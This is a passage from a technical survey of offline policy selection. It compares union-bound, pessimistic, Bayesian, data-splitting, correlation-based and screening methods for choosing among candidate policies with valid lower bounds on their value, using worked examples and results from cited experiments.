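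That may also explain why the self-normalised bound never found the best policy here, after doing so in every artificial trial in 2021. The 2021 candidates did not include the logging policy. A loose bound can still rank three new policies correctly, but it may not be tight enough to justify choosing one of them over the logging policy. The 2024 rewards were also noisier, and the smallest dataset left only 168 records for choosing a policy.

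The harmful picks all came from the seven datasets with fewer than 1,500 records. There, picking by the importance-weighted estimate gave a policy worse than the logging policy in 11 of 70 scenarios, and picking by the self-normalised estimate did so in 10. Caution made little difference on the four datasets with more than 5,000 records, because they had enough data and one policy was clearly best. Picking by the importance-weighted estimate found that policy in 39 of 40 scenarios, compared with 40 for the self-normalised estimate and 39 for logarithmic smoothing.

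In 2025, Ryu and colleagues tested a longer list of 48 candidates, produced by six training methods with eight settings each. They used 1%, 10% or all of the records in three datasets of a million records each, with 50 random repetitions. The logging policy chose a good classifier's label 90% of the time and picked a label at random otherwise. With ten labels, the classifier's label therefore had a probability of 0.91 and every other label had 0.01. If a candidate gave one of those other labels a probability of 1, its weight was 100 whenever the log contained that label.

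The table shows by what percentage the chosen policy outperformed a policy trained with plain importance weighting. The highest figure in each row is in bold.

| Dataset, share of records | Logarithmic smoothing | Empirical Bernstein | Betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| PenDigits, 1% | 34.93 | 41.34 | **44.02** |
| PenDigits, 10% | **23.60** | 22.67 | 22.74 |
| PenDigits, 100% | 3.02 | 3.77 | **4.01** |
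| SatImage, 1% | 30.88 | 33.76 | **36.14** |
| SatImage, 10% | 26.26 | 26.79 | **28.16** |
| SatImage, 100% | **17.84** | 17.68 | 16.35 |
| JPVowel, 1% | 40.60 | **44.58** | 44.51 |
| JPVowel, 10% | 27.30 | 27.84 | **28.59** |
| JPVowel, 100% | 0.87 | **1.59** | 1.40 |

The betting bound, which Ryu and colleagues developed, led in five of the nine cases. By their significance tests, it was the best or statistically indistinguishable from the best in all nine. On average, it led logarithmic smoothing by 2.3 percentage points and the much older and simpler empirical Bernstein bound by 0.7.

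The experiment is described as using δ = 0.1 for all three bounds, with no mention of dividing δ by 48. Dividing would not change the picks made by logarithmic smoothing with a fixed λ. With 10,000 records, it would widen the betting bound by roughly a quarter. It would increase the empirical Bernstein bound's variance term by half and more than double its range term, so the picks made with that bound are the most likely to change.

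### Caution or a better estimate

The 2021 tables don't include selection by the plain self-normalised estimate. The winning rule differed from the other rules both in using a lower bound and in its underlying estimate, so the results can't show which of the two mattered. Kuzborskij and colleagues concluded that selection must use confidence bounds, but their smoothed-weight bound did worse than a plain estimate on all the artificial data.

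The 2024 experiment includes the missing comparison. The self-normalised estimate found the best policy in 85 of 110 scenarios, and the best of the bounds, logarithmic smoothing, found it in 86. That lead depends on one dataset, arrhythmia, where the bound found the best policy in five of ten attempts and the estimate never did. On the other ten datasets, the estimate led by 85 to 81. Picking by the lower bound therefore didn't help to find the best policy, but it did prevent harmful choices when data were scarce. The quality of the bound also mattered a great deal, since the rules that used a lower bound found the best policy in anywhere from 0% to 78% of scenarios.

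The 2025 experiment can't show whether picking by the lower bound beats a greedy rule, because it compared three bounds with one another and didn't include a greedy rule. The improvements in its table are relative to a fixed policy that was one of the 48 candidates. If most of the others were better than that policy, even a random pick would show an improvement.

None of the three experiments was a demanding test of the union bound. With three candidates and δ = 0.01, the union bound raises the logarithm in the self-normalised bound from 5.3 to 6.4, which widens the main term by about 10%. In the 2024 test, the number of candidates did not affect which policy logarithmic smoothing or implicit exploration picked. The 2025 list was long enough for ln N to matter, but only if each candidate was given a smaller δ. The 2021 and 2024 lists also contained an ideal policy, whereas a team with 20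 versions of one agent usually has to choose between policies of similar value.

In the 2026 language-model tests by Schweisthal and colleagues, the benefit of using lower bounds was again to avoid replacing the current policy with a worse one.

### When caution costs more than it saves

A calculation with two candidates shows when each rule does badly. Suppose the team knows the value of version W almost exactly, but has run version U only 50 times, so its estimate has a standard error s of about 0.07. If U is worse than W by t standard errors, greedy selection picks U when U's estimate is too high by more than t standard errors. This happens with probability Φ(−t), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The average regret is s × t × Φ(−t), which reaches its maximum of 0.17s, or 0.012, when t is about 0.75. The maximum is the same if U is better than W.

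With two candidates and δ = 0.05, pessimistic selection deducts 1.96 standard errors from U's estimate. If U is worse, pessimistic selection almost never picks it. If U is better by t standard errors, it fails to pick U with probability Φ(1.96 − t). The average regret can then reach 1.03s, or 0.071, which is six times the maximum under greedy selection.

The next table repeats the calculation for a list of 20 versions, of which only W is well measured. It gives each rule's average regret at the gap in value where that regret is largest.

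| Situation | Greedy selection | Pessimistic selection |
|---|---|---|
| 2 candidates, W is best | 0.012 | under 0.001 |
| 2 candidates, U is best | 0.012 | 0.071 |
| 20 candidates, W is best and the other 19 are equally far behind | 0.078 | under 0.001 |
| 20 candidates, one poorly measured version is best and only W is close to it | 0.012 | 0.111 |

Greedy selection does badly when many rivals are poorly measured, because one of them is likely to get a lucky score. Pessimistic selection does badly when the best version is poorly measured, and a longer list makes this worse by increasing the deduction. Both losses grow roughly with the square root of ln N. An optimistic rule, which adds the width instead of subtracting it, also has a maximum loss of 0.071 with two candidates, but reaches it when W is best. A worst-case comparison therefore gives no general reason to prefer pessimism.

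The argument for pessimism also requires that the best candidate is likely to be well measured. This assumption is reasonable for hospital records if the doctors are competent, because policies close to their current practice will have narrow bounds and are probably good. It also fits the regret limits, where the only width that matters is the best candidate's.

The assumption is weaker when a policy is poorly measured for a reason unrelated to its value. If the team ran one version only 50 times because it was finished late, the small number of runs is no evidence that the version is bad. It may even be better than the others if the developers improved it over time. Pessimistic selection would still penalize it for the short test. For a single choice where only the value matters, the team would do better to run that version more often, or to use what it knows about the versions' likely values.

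### Choosing by what is probably true

Bayesian methods make that knowledge explicit. They start with a prior, a probability distribution for the values before the test, and update it with the data to get a posterior. If the versions' values scatter around m with standard deviation s, and an estimate has standard error e, the expected value of a version after the test is

m + (estimate − m) × s² / (s² + e²).

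This moves every estimate towards m, and moves the noisy ones furthest. In the earlier example, A scores 0.70 with a standard error of 0.04 and B scores 0.65 with a standard error of 0.02. If m is 0.60 and s is 0.05, the expected values are 0.661 for A and 0.643 for B, so A is picked. If s is only 0.02, they are 0.620 and 0.625, so B is picked. Adding 18 worthless versions to the list changes nothing unless it changes the team's view of m and s, whereas with lower bounds the additions alone switched the pick from A to B.

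For a single pick, the team needs only these expected values to keep average regret low. Expected regret is the expected value of the best candidate minus that of the chosen one, and the choice doesn't affect the first term.

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Policy Selection under Uncertainty*, argue that other aims require the whole posterior. Their example is a company that has many recommendation policies but can test only a few live. It may want the shortlist to include the best policy, or to include one nearly as good. Neither a list of estimates nor a list of lower bounds is enough to make the best choice for every such aim.

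Suppose the company knows that A has a value of 0.60 and B has 0.59, while C's posterior has a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.10. C comes last by mean and by lower bound. But if two policies go on to the live test, A and C are the better pair, because C has a fair chance of beating A, while B is known to be worse than A. After the test the company can keep whichever policy is better, and the expected value of the better one is 0.62 for A and C, compared with 0.60 for A and B.

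To find the best ranking, Yang and colleagues draw many sets of possible values from the posterior. They score every ordering of the candidates against each set, using the user's chosen measure, and keep the ordering with the best average score. In its simplest form, this method works only for short lists, since 20 candidates have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings.

The harder task is to obtain the posterior from logged data. The paper's method, BayesDICE, estimates how often the candidate policy would encounter each pair of situation and action, relative to how often that pair occurs in the logs. These ratios must satisfy a balance condition, because a policy can only be in a situation if it started there or its earlier actions led there. BayesDICE fits a distribution over the ratios that stays close to the prior and satisfies an approximate form of this condition with high probability. Weighting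 the recorded rewards by ratios drawn from that distribution gives a distribution for the policy's value. The user doesn't need to know the probabilities with which the logging policy chose its actions.

Yang and colleagues report that this procedure significantly outperformed both ranking by the mean and ranking by the lower bound across a range of tasks. They also report that ranking by lower bounds did not always reduce regret. Their claim is about the quality of rankings, and the procedure doesn't replace the reported bound, because a Bayesian probability depends on the prior and on the approximations used to compute the posterior. A team can rank candidates this way and still report the simultaneous lower bound of the one it picks.

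### Tasks with many steps

In the three experiments, policies choose a single action. Over many steps, the importance weights multiply, as in the hill-climbing exercise, and useful records become rare. If the logging policy chooses between two actions with equal probability and the candidate policy is deterministic, about one 20-step attempt in a million matches the candidate's choices at every step.

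Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) asked in *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* whether selection could avoid this problem. Selection might seem easier than evaluation, since the user only has to find the best policy, not estimate every policy's value accurately.

Liu and colleagues first show that selecting a policy is never much harder than evaluating one. Suppose a method can estimate any one candidate's value to within ε/2 with error probability δ/N. By the union bound, all N estimates are within ε/2 with probability at least 1 − δ, and the candidate with the highest estimate is then at most ε worse than the best. The same logs work for every candidate, so selection needs no more data than evaluating one policy at accuracy ε/2 and error probability δ/N. Liu and colleagues regard the extra logarithm from dividing δ by N as negligible in practice,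 because the number of candidates is usually much smaller than the number of recorded attempts. The argument uses greedy selection, so the result doesn't depend on pessimism.

Their second result is that selection is just as hard as evaluation in the worst case. The proof uses a selection method to measure the value of a policy. It adds a first step to the task with two options: end the task with a known reward r, or continue with the policy. The selection method's choice between them shows whether the policy's value is above or below r.

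Repeating this with different values of r narrows the range that contains the true value. If values lie between 0 and 1, the search starts at r = 0.5. If the method selects continuing, the next r is 0.75, and otherwise it is 0.25. Each answer halves the remaining range, so five answers reduce it to about 0.03. When r is within ε of the true value, either answer is acceptable, so the final estimate is accurate only to within a little more than ε. If each answer is wrong with probability at most δ, then by the union bound the probability of any error among m answers is at most mδ. A selection method that needed much less data than evaluation could therefore be used to evaluate a policy with little data, which is impossible wherever evaluation is known to require a lot.

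Selection can still be easy in some cases. If all the candidates have the same value, any pick is right, even if measuring that value takes a lot of data.

For tasks with H steps and A actions at each step, Liu and colleagues show that choosing a policy requires, in the worst case, at least about A^(H−1)/ε² recorded attempts, ignoring constants and logarithms. With two actions, 20 steps and ε = 0.1, this is about 52 million. Each extra step doubles that number, while going from one candidate to 20 adds only a logarithmic factor. The limit applies to every selection method, so replacing products of weights with visit ratios, as BayesDICE does, can't remove it without further assumptions.

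Practical methods therefore assume more about the task or the data. Fitted Q evaluation estimates a policy's value by learning a function that predicts the future reward from each situation and action. It works with a reasonable amount of data if the logs cover what all the candidates would do and the chosen type of function can represent the true values. Neither condition is easy to check. Liu and colleagues tested the method on two Atari video games, with five sets of evaluation data and 90 policies that one algorithm had trained under different settings. The estimates correlated poorly with the policies' true performance, and Liu and colleagues concluded that they were not effective for ranking the policies.

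Liu and colleagues propose choosing policies by Bellman error instead. A function that predicts future reward should, on average, give a prediction equal to the next reward plus its prediction for the following step. The Bellman error measures how far the function departs from this. Their method, Identifiable BE Selection, estimates the error for each candidate policy's function and picks the policy with the smallest error. It generally needs stronger conditions than estimating each policy's value does, but it can use less data when those conditions hold, and the user can tune it by checking its predictions on records held back from training. In their experiments, it needed less data than other methods based on Bellman errors. But the Bellman error doesn't estimate a policy's value, so the user would still need a separate lower bound to promise a level of performance.

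## Getting the guarantee at a lower price

For 20 versions with 1,000 runs each and a success rate around 60%, the union bound increases the deduction from 0.0255 to 0.0435. Much of this increase protects the team against errors it would never make, such as choosing a version that is far behind the best. Several methods avoid part of the increase, but each requires spare data, prior knowledge of the candidates, or an approximation.

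### Choosing on one part of the data and testing on the rest

A team can pick a policy using one part of its data and compute that policy's lower bound from the rest. Luck that helped the policy win on the first part doesn't affect its score on the second. Only one bound has to hold, so it can use all of δ, and its width no longer includes ln N.

Thomas and colleagues based their 2015 policy improvement procedure on this idea. They explain that without it, a program that tests two policies on the same data and returns one that passes can have an error rate as high as 2δ, and searching over many policies raises the rate further. Their procedure has four steps.

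1. The user sets δ and a level of performance that the new policy must reach, such as the value of the policy already in use.
2. The program puts a fifth of the records in a training set and four fifths in a test set.
3. It searches the training set for a single policy. For each policy it predicts the lower bound that a test set of the given size would produce. Among the policies whose predicted bound reaches the required level, it takes the one with the highest estimated value. If there are none, it takes the policy with the highest predicted bound.
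4. It computes that policy's lower bound from the test set, once. If the bound reaches the required level, the program returns the policy. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

The prediction in step 3 matters because the program tests the policy only once. A policy with a high estimate but highly variable weighted rewards would probably fail. Allowing the program to return nothing preserves the guarantee, since it never has to return a policy that failed the test.

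The search in step 3 can cover infinitely many policies, because the bound doesn't depend on how many are searched. But with few records, the search tends to find a policy that looks excellent in the training set and then fails the test. Thomas and colleagues reduced this problem by mixing each new policy with the initial one and choosing the proportions by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the training set to check the result. On the hill-climbing exercise, the procedure with the fully valid bound found improvements from 900 recorded attempts without mixing, and from 400 with it.

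They also ran the procedure repeatedly, collecting new records with each improved policy and keeping the old test records for later tests. This breaks the strict guarantee after the first change of policy, because the old test records have by then influenced which policies are tested. The measured error rate was still far below the permitted 5%, at zero in two of the three tasks and under 0.6% in the third.

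#### When a split gives a narrower bound

Suppose a fraction f of the n records goes into the test set. Under Hoeffding's inequality the width is √( ln(1/δ) / (2fn) ), compared with √( ln(N/δ) / (2n) ) for the union bound on all the data. The split gives the narrower bound if

N > (1/δ)^((1 − f)/f).

With half the data in the test set, the exponent is 1, so splitting gives a narrower bound than the union bound only when N exceeds 1/δ, which is 20 for δ = 0.05. With four fifths in the test set, the exponent is ¼ and N must exceed only about 2.1. For the 20 versions, testing on half the data gives a width of 0.055, the same as the union bound, and testing on four fifths gives 0.043.

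Splitting the data looks even better with the tighter bounds that suit success counts. Under the normal approximation, splitting it in half gives a narrower margin than the union bound when there are more than about five candidates.

Splitting the data tends to raise the reported bound when there is a clear leader, and to lower it when many candidates are nearly equal. The split narrows the gap between the score and its bound, but it also removes the boost that the winner's score gets from luck in the full data. If all 20 versions succeed 60% of the time, the top score in the full data averages 0.629 and its exact simultaneous bound is about 0.585. After a one-fifth split, the chosen version's score on the 800 test runs averages 0.60 and its bound is about 0.571. If one version succeeds 60% of the time and the rest are far behind, luck plays no part in the choice, and the bounds are about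 0.556 with the union bound and 0.571 with the split.

The team also chooses less well, because it has less data to choose with. If the versions' true values have a standard deviation of 0.05, picking the top score loses about 0.004 on average with 1,000 runs per version, 0.008 with 500 and 0.017 with 200. Using one-fifth of the runs to choose therefore loses about as much value in this case as it takes off the Hoeffding width.

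#### Spending the test runs on the winner

These comparisons assume that the data already exist, as logged data do. In a direct trial the team can do much better, because it can use the first runs to decide which version to run more. Out of 20,000 runs, it could give each version 900 and then run the winner another 2,000 times. If the bound uses only the new runs, its width is 0.018 instead of 0.0435, and the choice is almost as good as with 1,000 runs each. If the team gives each version 200 runs and the winner another 16,000, the width falls to 0.006, but the choice is less reliable.

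A team that doesn't want to depend on one winner can test several finalists in the second part and apply the union bound only to them. With three finalists and 800 test runs each, the Hoeffding width is 0.051, compared with 0.055 for the full list.

Splitting suits long lists, lists of unknown length, and any trial in which new runs are easy to collect. It assumes only that the two parts of the data are independent, and it adds no approximation. Its main weakness with existing data is that the result depends on how the records were divided. When the candidates are close in value, another random split may select a different one.

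### Giving likelier candidates more of the error probability

The shares of δ can be unequal, so a team that expects a particular version to win can give it a large share. This tightens that version's bound and loosens the others only slightly.

Suppose the team gives half of δ to its newest version and divides the other half equally among the remaining 19. With 1,000 runs and Hoeffding's inequality, the newest version's width falls from 0.055 to 0.043, and the width for each of the others rises to 0.058. The lower bound on the selected version is therefore 0.012 higher if the team selects the newest version and 0.003 lower if it selects another.

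A candidate given a fraction p of δ has ln(1/δ) + ln(1/p) in its width, compared with ln(1/δ) + ln N under equal division. If the team knew each candidate's probability of being chosen, it could minimize the average of ln(1/p) by setting each candidate's p to that probability. If the team guesses the favourite wrong, the reported bound is lower than it could have been, but the guarantee still holds.

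The same idea works for a list with no fixed end. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … equals π²/6, so the team can give the candidate in place j the share

δⱼ = 6δ / (π²j²),

and the shares will never add up to more than δ, however many candidates follow. The table shows what each place costs with 1,000 runs and δ = 0.05.

| Candidate | Share of δ | Added to ln(1/δ) | Hoeffding width |
|---|---|---|---|
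| Place 1 on the unlimited list | 61% | 0.5 | 0.042 |
| Place 3 | 6.8% | 2.7 | 0.053 |
| Place 10 | 0.61% | 5.1 | 0.064 |
| Place 100 | 0.0061% | 9.7 | 0.080 |
| Any place on a fixed list of 20 | 5% | 3.0 | 0.055 |
| Any place on a fixed list of 100 | 1% | 4.6 | 0.062 |

For candidate 100, the unlimited list adds about 9.7 to ln(1/δ), roughly twice the 4.6 that a fixed list of 100 adds. For the first seven candidates, the added term is smaller than it would be on that fixed list. The unlimited list is therefore a good choice if the team can put the strongest candidates near the front and doesn't know how many will follow.

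The team can base the shares and the order on earlier tests, on the developers' judgement, or on the first part of a split data set, but not on the test results. Unequal shares need no assumption about the candidates' errors and work at any sample size. They don't help if the team has no idea which candidate will win.

### Using the correlation between candidates

The union bound is stricter than necessary when the candidates' errors are correlated, as they are for versions tested on the same tasks. In the October 2026 revision of their paper, Chernozhukov and colleagues replace it with a calculation based on the largest error among the candidates. They divide each candidate's error by its standard error, so that imprecise candidates count no more than precise ones.

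1. From the data, compute each candidate's estimate, its standard error, and the correlations between the candidates' errors.
2. Simulate a set of N normal errors with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and those correlations. Note the largest.
3. Repeat this many times, and find the number q that the largest error exceeds in a share δ of the simulations.
4. Deduct q standard errors from every estimate. Pick the candidate with the highest result and report that result.

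The rule works because all the lower bounds hold exactly when the largest standardised error is no greater than q. The simulation estimates the probability of that single event directly, without adding up N separate probabilities.

How much this saves depends on the correlation. The next table is for 20 versions, each with a 60% success rate and 1,000 runs, with δ = 0.05 and the same correlation between every pair. The last column gives the number of runs needed to match the union bound's width.

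| Correlation | Standard errors deducted | Width | Runs needed, relative to the union bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.80 | 0.043 | 99% |
| 0.5 | 2.65 | 0.041 | 89% |
| 0.77 | 2.40 | 0.037 | 73% |
| 0.9 | 2.18 | 0.034 | 60% |
| 1 | 1.645 | 0.0255 | 34% |

In the earlier paired test, both versions solved 570 of the 1,000 tasks, and their results had a correlation of 0.77. If all 20 versions were that correlated, the team could use about a quarter fewer runs.

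#### Public spending

The comparison of American social programmes by Chernozhukov and colleagues, described earlier, shows how precision affects the rule's choice. The package of employment support services has an estimate of 1.39 and a standard error of 1.11, while Medicaid for single adults has an estimate of 1.16 and a standard error of 0.04.

The deduction is about 3.19 standard errors, which is about 3.5 for the support package and only 0.13 for Medicaid. Medicaid alone therefore has a bound of about 1.03. Moving about 3% of the budget from Medicaid to job training, which has an estimate of 1.38 and a standard error of 0.40, raises the bound to 1.04. The first small part of that shift raises the estimate and also slightly lowers the standard error, because the estimates come from separate studies and their errors partly cancel.

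The rule can handle infinitely many mixtures because all their errors come from the same eight numbers. If the estimates are independent, no simulation is necessary. When at least one of the eight standardised errors is positive, the largest error over all mixtures is the square root of the sum of the squares of the positive ones. Its distribution depends only on the number of programmes.

Allowing mixtures requires a larger deduction. If the planner could only fund one programme in full, the deduction for the eight candidates would be about 2.49 standard errors. Medicaid's bound would then be about 1.06, higher than the 1.04 for the best mixture. For the six programmes for young people, mixtures do raise the bound, but by less than the paper's comparison suggests. The paper compares the mixture's bound of 0.76 with 0.48 for Head Start alone, but the 0.48 uses the deduction for all mixtures.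 If the only candidates were the six whole programmes, Head Start's bound would be about 0.72.

#### Finite lists

The paper's appendix applies the rule to three finite lists of policies, using data from randomised experiments. The largest list comes from an experiment in Kenya that offered people different ways of saving for health costs, such as a locked box or a shared fund. Each policy assigns one of five options, including no help, to each of four groups defined by sex and marital status, so there are 5⁴ = 625 policies. Two policies that assign the same options to three of the four groups share much of their data, so the errors in their estimated values are correlated.

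With 691 participants, the policy with the highest estimate had an expected health investment of 890 Kenyan shillings but a lower bound of only 100. The rule chose a policy with an estimate of 587 and a lower bound of 366. The other two experiments had fewer policies, and the rule made less difference. Among 75 ways of encouraging immunisation in India, it chose the policy with the highest estimate when the outcome was vaccinations per dollar. Among 81 policies for encouraging sobriety in rickshaw drivers, it raised the lower bound on the share of days worked only from 0.857 to 0.858.

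Chernozhukov and colleagues also ran simulations in which they treated these estimates as the true values. On the savings list, the rule's average regret was 28% of the best value, compared with 16% for greedy selection, because the best policy was the least precisely measured. On the sobriety list, the rule's average regret was 0.8%, compared with 1.4% for greedy selection. The rule gave a higher average reported bound in all the simulations. They drew the errors independently, so these results don't measure the benefit of using the correlations.

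#### An approximate guarantee

The guarantee is approximate, unlike those from Hoeffding's inequality or the exact binomial bound. It requires the errors to be approximately jointly normal and the estimated correlations to be close to the true ones. The true error probability then approaches δ as the data grow. For success rates near 95%, even 1,000 runs may be too few, as the earlier comparison with the exact bound showed. The public-spending example adds further uncertainty because Chernozhukov and colleagues inferred the standard errors from published intervals, some of which were asymmetric.

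The rule suits long lists of similar candidates that are all evaluated on the same large set of tasks or records. For a short list of independent candidates, applying the union bound to exact binomial bounds gives almost equally tight bounds with no approximation error.

### Correcting only for candidates that could have won

If 16 of the 20 versions are so weak that luck could never put them first, the union bound should only need to cover the other four. The team doesn't know in advance which versions are that weak, but it can use a small part of δ to identify them.

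A short argument gives a basic version of this correction for the highest scorer, when all the standard errors are equal.

1. The team reserves a tenth of δ, or 0.005. With 20 versions, the probability that any score is more than 3.66 standard errors from its true value, in either direction, is at most 0.005.
2. If no score is that far off, the winner's true value is at most 2 × 3.66 standard errors below the best true value. The versions with true values in that range form a fixed set, although the team can't see which they are.
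3. Every version in the fixed set then has a score within 4 × 3.66, or 14.6, standard errors of the top score. The number of versions that score within this distance is therefore at least as large as the fixed set.
4. The team divides the remaining 0.045 by that number and computes the winner's bound.

The bound can be false only if step 1 fails or a bound for some version in the fixed set is false. These have probabilities of at most 0.005 and 0.045, so the bound is false with probability at most 0.005 + 0.045 = 0.05.

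If only four versions score within 14.6 standard errors of the top score, the deduction falls from 2.81 to 2.28 standard errors, and the width from 0.0435 to 0.035. With 1,000 runs per version, 14.6 standard errors is about 0.23, so if the top score is 0.63, a version has to score below about 0.40 to drop out. With 10,000 runs per version, the distance shrinks to about 0.07.

Zrnic and Fithian's work on the winner's curse also concerns the option with the highest estimate. Chernozhukov and colleagues list it among several methods that give a confidence set for that option's value. These methods suit a team that has already decided to deploy that option and only needs a number to report.

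#### Screening for pessimistic selection

The screening method of Chernozhukov and colleagues covers pessimistic selection with unequal standard errors and correlated candidates. It reserves a tenth of δ to compute an upper bound for every candidate and a deliberately low benchmark for the chosen policy's value. If a candidate's upper bound is below the benchmark, the method subtracts the shortfall, measured in standard errors, from that candidate's simulated error before taking the largest error across candidates. A candidate with a large shortfall almost never produces the largest error, so it stops affecting the deduction.

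The benchmark has to be low because the reported bound must hold for whichever candidate the rule picks, and screening can change the pick. For 20 independent candidates with equal standard errors, the method starts to discount a candidate only when that candidate is about 13.8 standard errors behind the leader, which is close to the 14.6 in the simpler argument.

Screening correctly keeps a noisy rival on the list even if its estimate is lower. In one of the paper's examples, the leader has an estimate of 1.00 with a standard error of 0.02, a rival has 0.90 with 0.30, and a third policy has 0.50 with 0.02. Screening removes only the third, which lowers the deduction from 2.121 to 2.000 standard errors and raises the reported bound from 0.958 to 0.960. The smaller deduction also makes the rule slightly more likely to pick the noisy rival, which raises the average regret from 0.0009 to 0.0013.

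Screening didn't help in the public-spending example because it screened out none of the programmes or mixtures. Housing vouchers had an estimate of 0.65 with a standard error of 0.02, well below Medicaid's 1.16, but their upper bound of 0.734 was just above the benchmark of 0.717. Screening still used a tenth of δ, which lowered the reported bound from 1.038 to 1.036 for adults and from 0.759 to 0.746 for young people.

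The team must decide before seeing the data whether to screen, because if the team computes the bounds with and without screening and reports the higher one, the error probability can exceed δ. Screening is worthwhile when a list contains many precisely measured candidates that are clearly inferior, which may be true of a list of all possible treatment rules.

### Adding noise to the choice

A choice that hardly depends on any single record can't overfit chance patterns in the data by much. *SNPL* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025) adds random noise to the choice to make it less sensitive to the data, which lets it use the whole data set both to choose policies and to test them.

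They define sensitivity with a condition from research on data privacy. A selection method is ε-stable if replacing any one record changes the probability of any outcome of the selection by a factor of at most e^ε. With ε = 0, the choice ignores the data completely, and the chosen policy needs no correction. A small ε requires a small one. If ε = κ/√n, a bound for the selected policies is valid at error probability δ if the user computes it at the smaller error probability

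δ′ = (δ − d) × e^(−κ²/2 − κ√(ln(2/d)/2)),

where d is any number between 0 and δ. The user picks the d that makes δ′ as large as possible. For δ = 0.1, this gives a δ′ of about 0.081 with κ = 0.1 and 0.035 with κ = 0.5.

The method searches for a policy that improves on a baseline without harming other outcomes, such as one that keeps more users without sending too many text messages.

1. For each policy, compute a lower bound on its advantage over the baseline for every outcome that needs protection, and take the lowest of these bounds.
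2. Add random noise to this number, and compare it with a threshold of zero that also has noise added. Put the policy on a shortlist if it passes.
3. Stop when the shortlist has a set number of policies, such as ten, or when there are no more policies to examine.
4. Compute new bounds without noise for the shortlisted policies, dividing δ′ among them and their protected outcomes.
5. Among the policies whose bounds are all above zero, choose the one with the highest estimate for the main outcome. If there are none, keep the baseline.

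The bounds are narrower because the union bound in step 4 covers only the shortlist. Cho and colleagues tested the method on a technology company's text-message experiment, with 2,949 policies, two protected outcomes and δ = 0.1. With a union bound over the full list, the logarithmic term in the width is ln(2 × 2,949/0.1), or about 11.0. The shortlist of ten reduces this term to ln(2 × 10/0.081), or about 5.5, which makes the bounds about 29% narrower.

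They drew samples of various sizes from about 13,000 records and ran 300 simulations. They compared their method with the union bound and with data splits that used 25%, 50% or 75% of the records to choose a policy. They report that their method found acceptable policies up to 300% more often and increased the gains by up to 150%. Neither their method nor the union bound returned a policy that broke the required limits at any sample size.

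The noisy screening may not have caused these gains. The noise in step 2 has a scale of 4Bη/ε, where η is the size of the shortlist and B is the most that one record can change a policy's lowest bound. For the finite-sample version of the method, the paper's formula makes B at least 8/n in this experiment. With η = 10 and ε = 0.1/√n, the scale is then at least 3,200/√n, or 28 for n = 13,000 records. The outcomes lie between 0 and 1, so noise of this size hides any difference between the policies. Good and bad policies have almost the same chance of passing, so the shortlist is close to a random draw from the policies examined first.

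If the experiment followed these settings, most of the advantage over the union bound came from having a short list. A team could get the same advantage by drawing ten policies at random before the analysis, and could then use the full δ of 0.1. A random draw can work well here because the experiment had already used most of its 1.2 million records to build a list of promising policies.

The noise shrinks as the data grow, but reducing its scale to 0.01 with these settings would take about 100 billion records. For 20 versions with 1,000 runs each, the method gives no benefit. Splitting the data also avoids most of the penalty for comparing many policies, and the resulting choice depends on how good the policies are.

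### Which method suits which problem

The widths in the table are for 20 versions with 1,000 runs each, a success rate of 60% and δ = 0.05, using the normal approximation.

| Method | Number of candidates | Correlation | Sample size | Width in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Union bound with equal shares | Up to a few dozen | Low or unknown | Any, with exact bounds | 0.0435 |
| Split of existing data, one fifth to choose | Large, infinite or unknown | Any | Large enough to choose well on a fifth | 0.028 |
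| Direct trial, 900 runs each and 2,000 new runs for the winner | Any number the team can afford to run | Any | New runs must be available | 0.018 |
| Unequal shares, half of δ for the favourite | Any, including lists with no fixed end | Any | Any, with exact bounds | 0.030 if the favourite wins |
| Largest simulated error | Large | High, here 0.77 | Large enough for the normal approximation | 0.037 |
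| Correction for near-winners, or screening | Large, with many clearly inferior candidates | Any | Large enough to put weak candidates about 14 standard errors behind | 0.035 if four versions remain |
| Noisy shortlist | Thousands | Any | Far larger than in most applications | No gain |

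## How the guarantee is lost, and how to check

The union bound holds for any events, so that step of the proof never fails. The guarantee fails when a single candidate's bound is false more often than δ/N, or when the user could have reported any of more than N candidates. Neither mistake is visible in the reported bound, which still looks reasonable.

### Candidates trained on the evaluation data

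Step 1 of the proof computes each candidate's bound with error probability δ/N, assuming that the data played no part in producing that candidate. If the team trains and evaluates a policy on the same data, N should count every policy that the training could have produced. For a policy with continuous parameters, that number is infinite.

The 2021 selection experiment shows how wrong the estimates can be. Kuzborskij and colleagues fitted two of their three candidates by maximising an estimate of value. They say that candidates may be trained on the logged data, and mention no separate training records. The self-normalised estimate can reach 1 if a policy favours the recorded actions that earned a reward and avoids the ones that didn't. On the isolet dataset, the candidate fitted to maximise this estimate had an estimate of 1.000. The other fitted candidate had a smoothed-weight estimate of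 1.68, although no policy can have a value above 1.

These scores were misleading. Policies picked by the doubly robust estimate earned 0.21 on isolet's test data. The ideal policy earns more than 0.9, so most of those picks must have been fitted candidates. On seven of the eight real datasets, the candidate fitted to the self-normalised estimate had a higher average self-normalised estimate than the ideal policy. Selection by the lower bound avoided this candidate because the width subtracted from its estimate was so large. On isolet, subtracting 1.229 left the fitted candidate with a bound of zero, while the ideal policy's bound was about 0.47. The test rewards came from separate data, so the comparison of selection rules is still valid, but the stated error probability doesn't cover candidates fitted to the records used to compute the bounds.

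Sakhi and colleagues avoided the problem in 2024 by training on one part of each dataset and selecting on another. A team that suspects the same data was used for both can score the candidates on new data. If scores drop sharply for the trained candidates but not for the fixed ones, that suggests overfitting.

If the data are too few to divide, the team can use a bound that covers every policy the training might produce. Sakhi and colleagues derive one of the type called PAC-Bayesian. The user fixes a probability distribution P over policies before seeing the records, and may then choose any other distribution Q after seeing them. The deployed policy draws at random from Q. In the width, ln(N/δ) becomes

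KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If Q is a single policy to which P gave probability p, the divergence is ln(1/p), just as if that policy had received a share p of δ. Training that moves far from P therefore costs more than training that stays close.

The experiments covered 200 scenarios on four image datasets, each with at least 57,000 records, and used the same records to train the policy and to bound its value. On average, the bound guaranteed 26% of the largest possible improvement over the logging policy, and the trained policies achieved 37%.

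### Candidates left out of the count

Step 3 of the proof adds up N error probabilities. If the team tried 200 versions but divided δ by 20, the 200 terms of 0.0025 add up to 0.5 instead of δ = 0.05. If all 200 versions are equally good and the team tests them independently, the winner's bound is false with probability 39%. Dividing by 200, as the proof requires, would have raised the width only from 0.0435 to 0.054.

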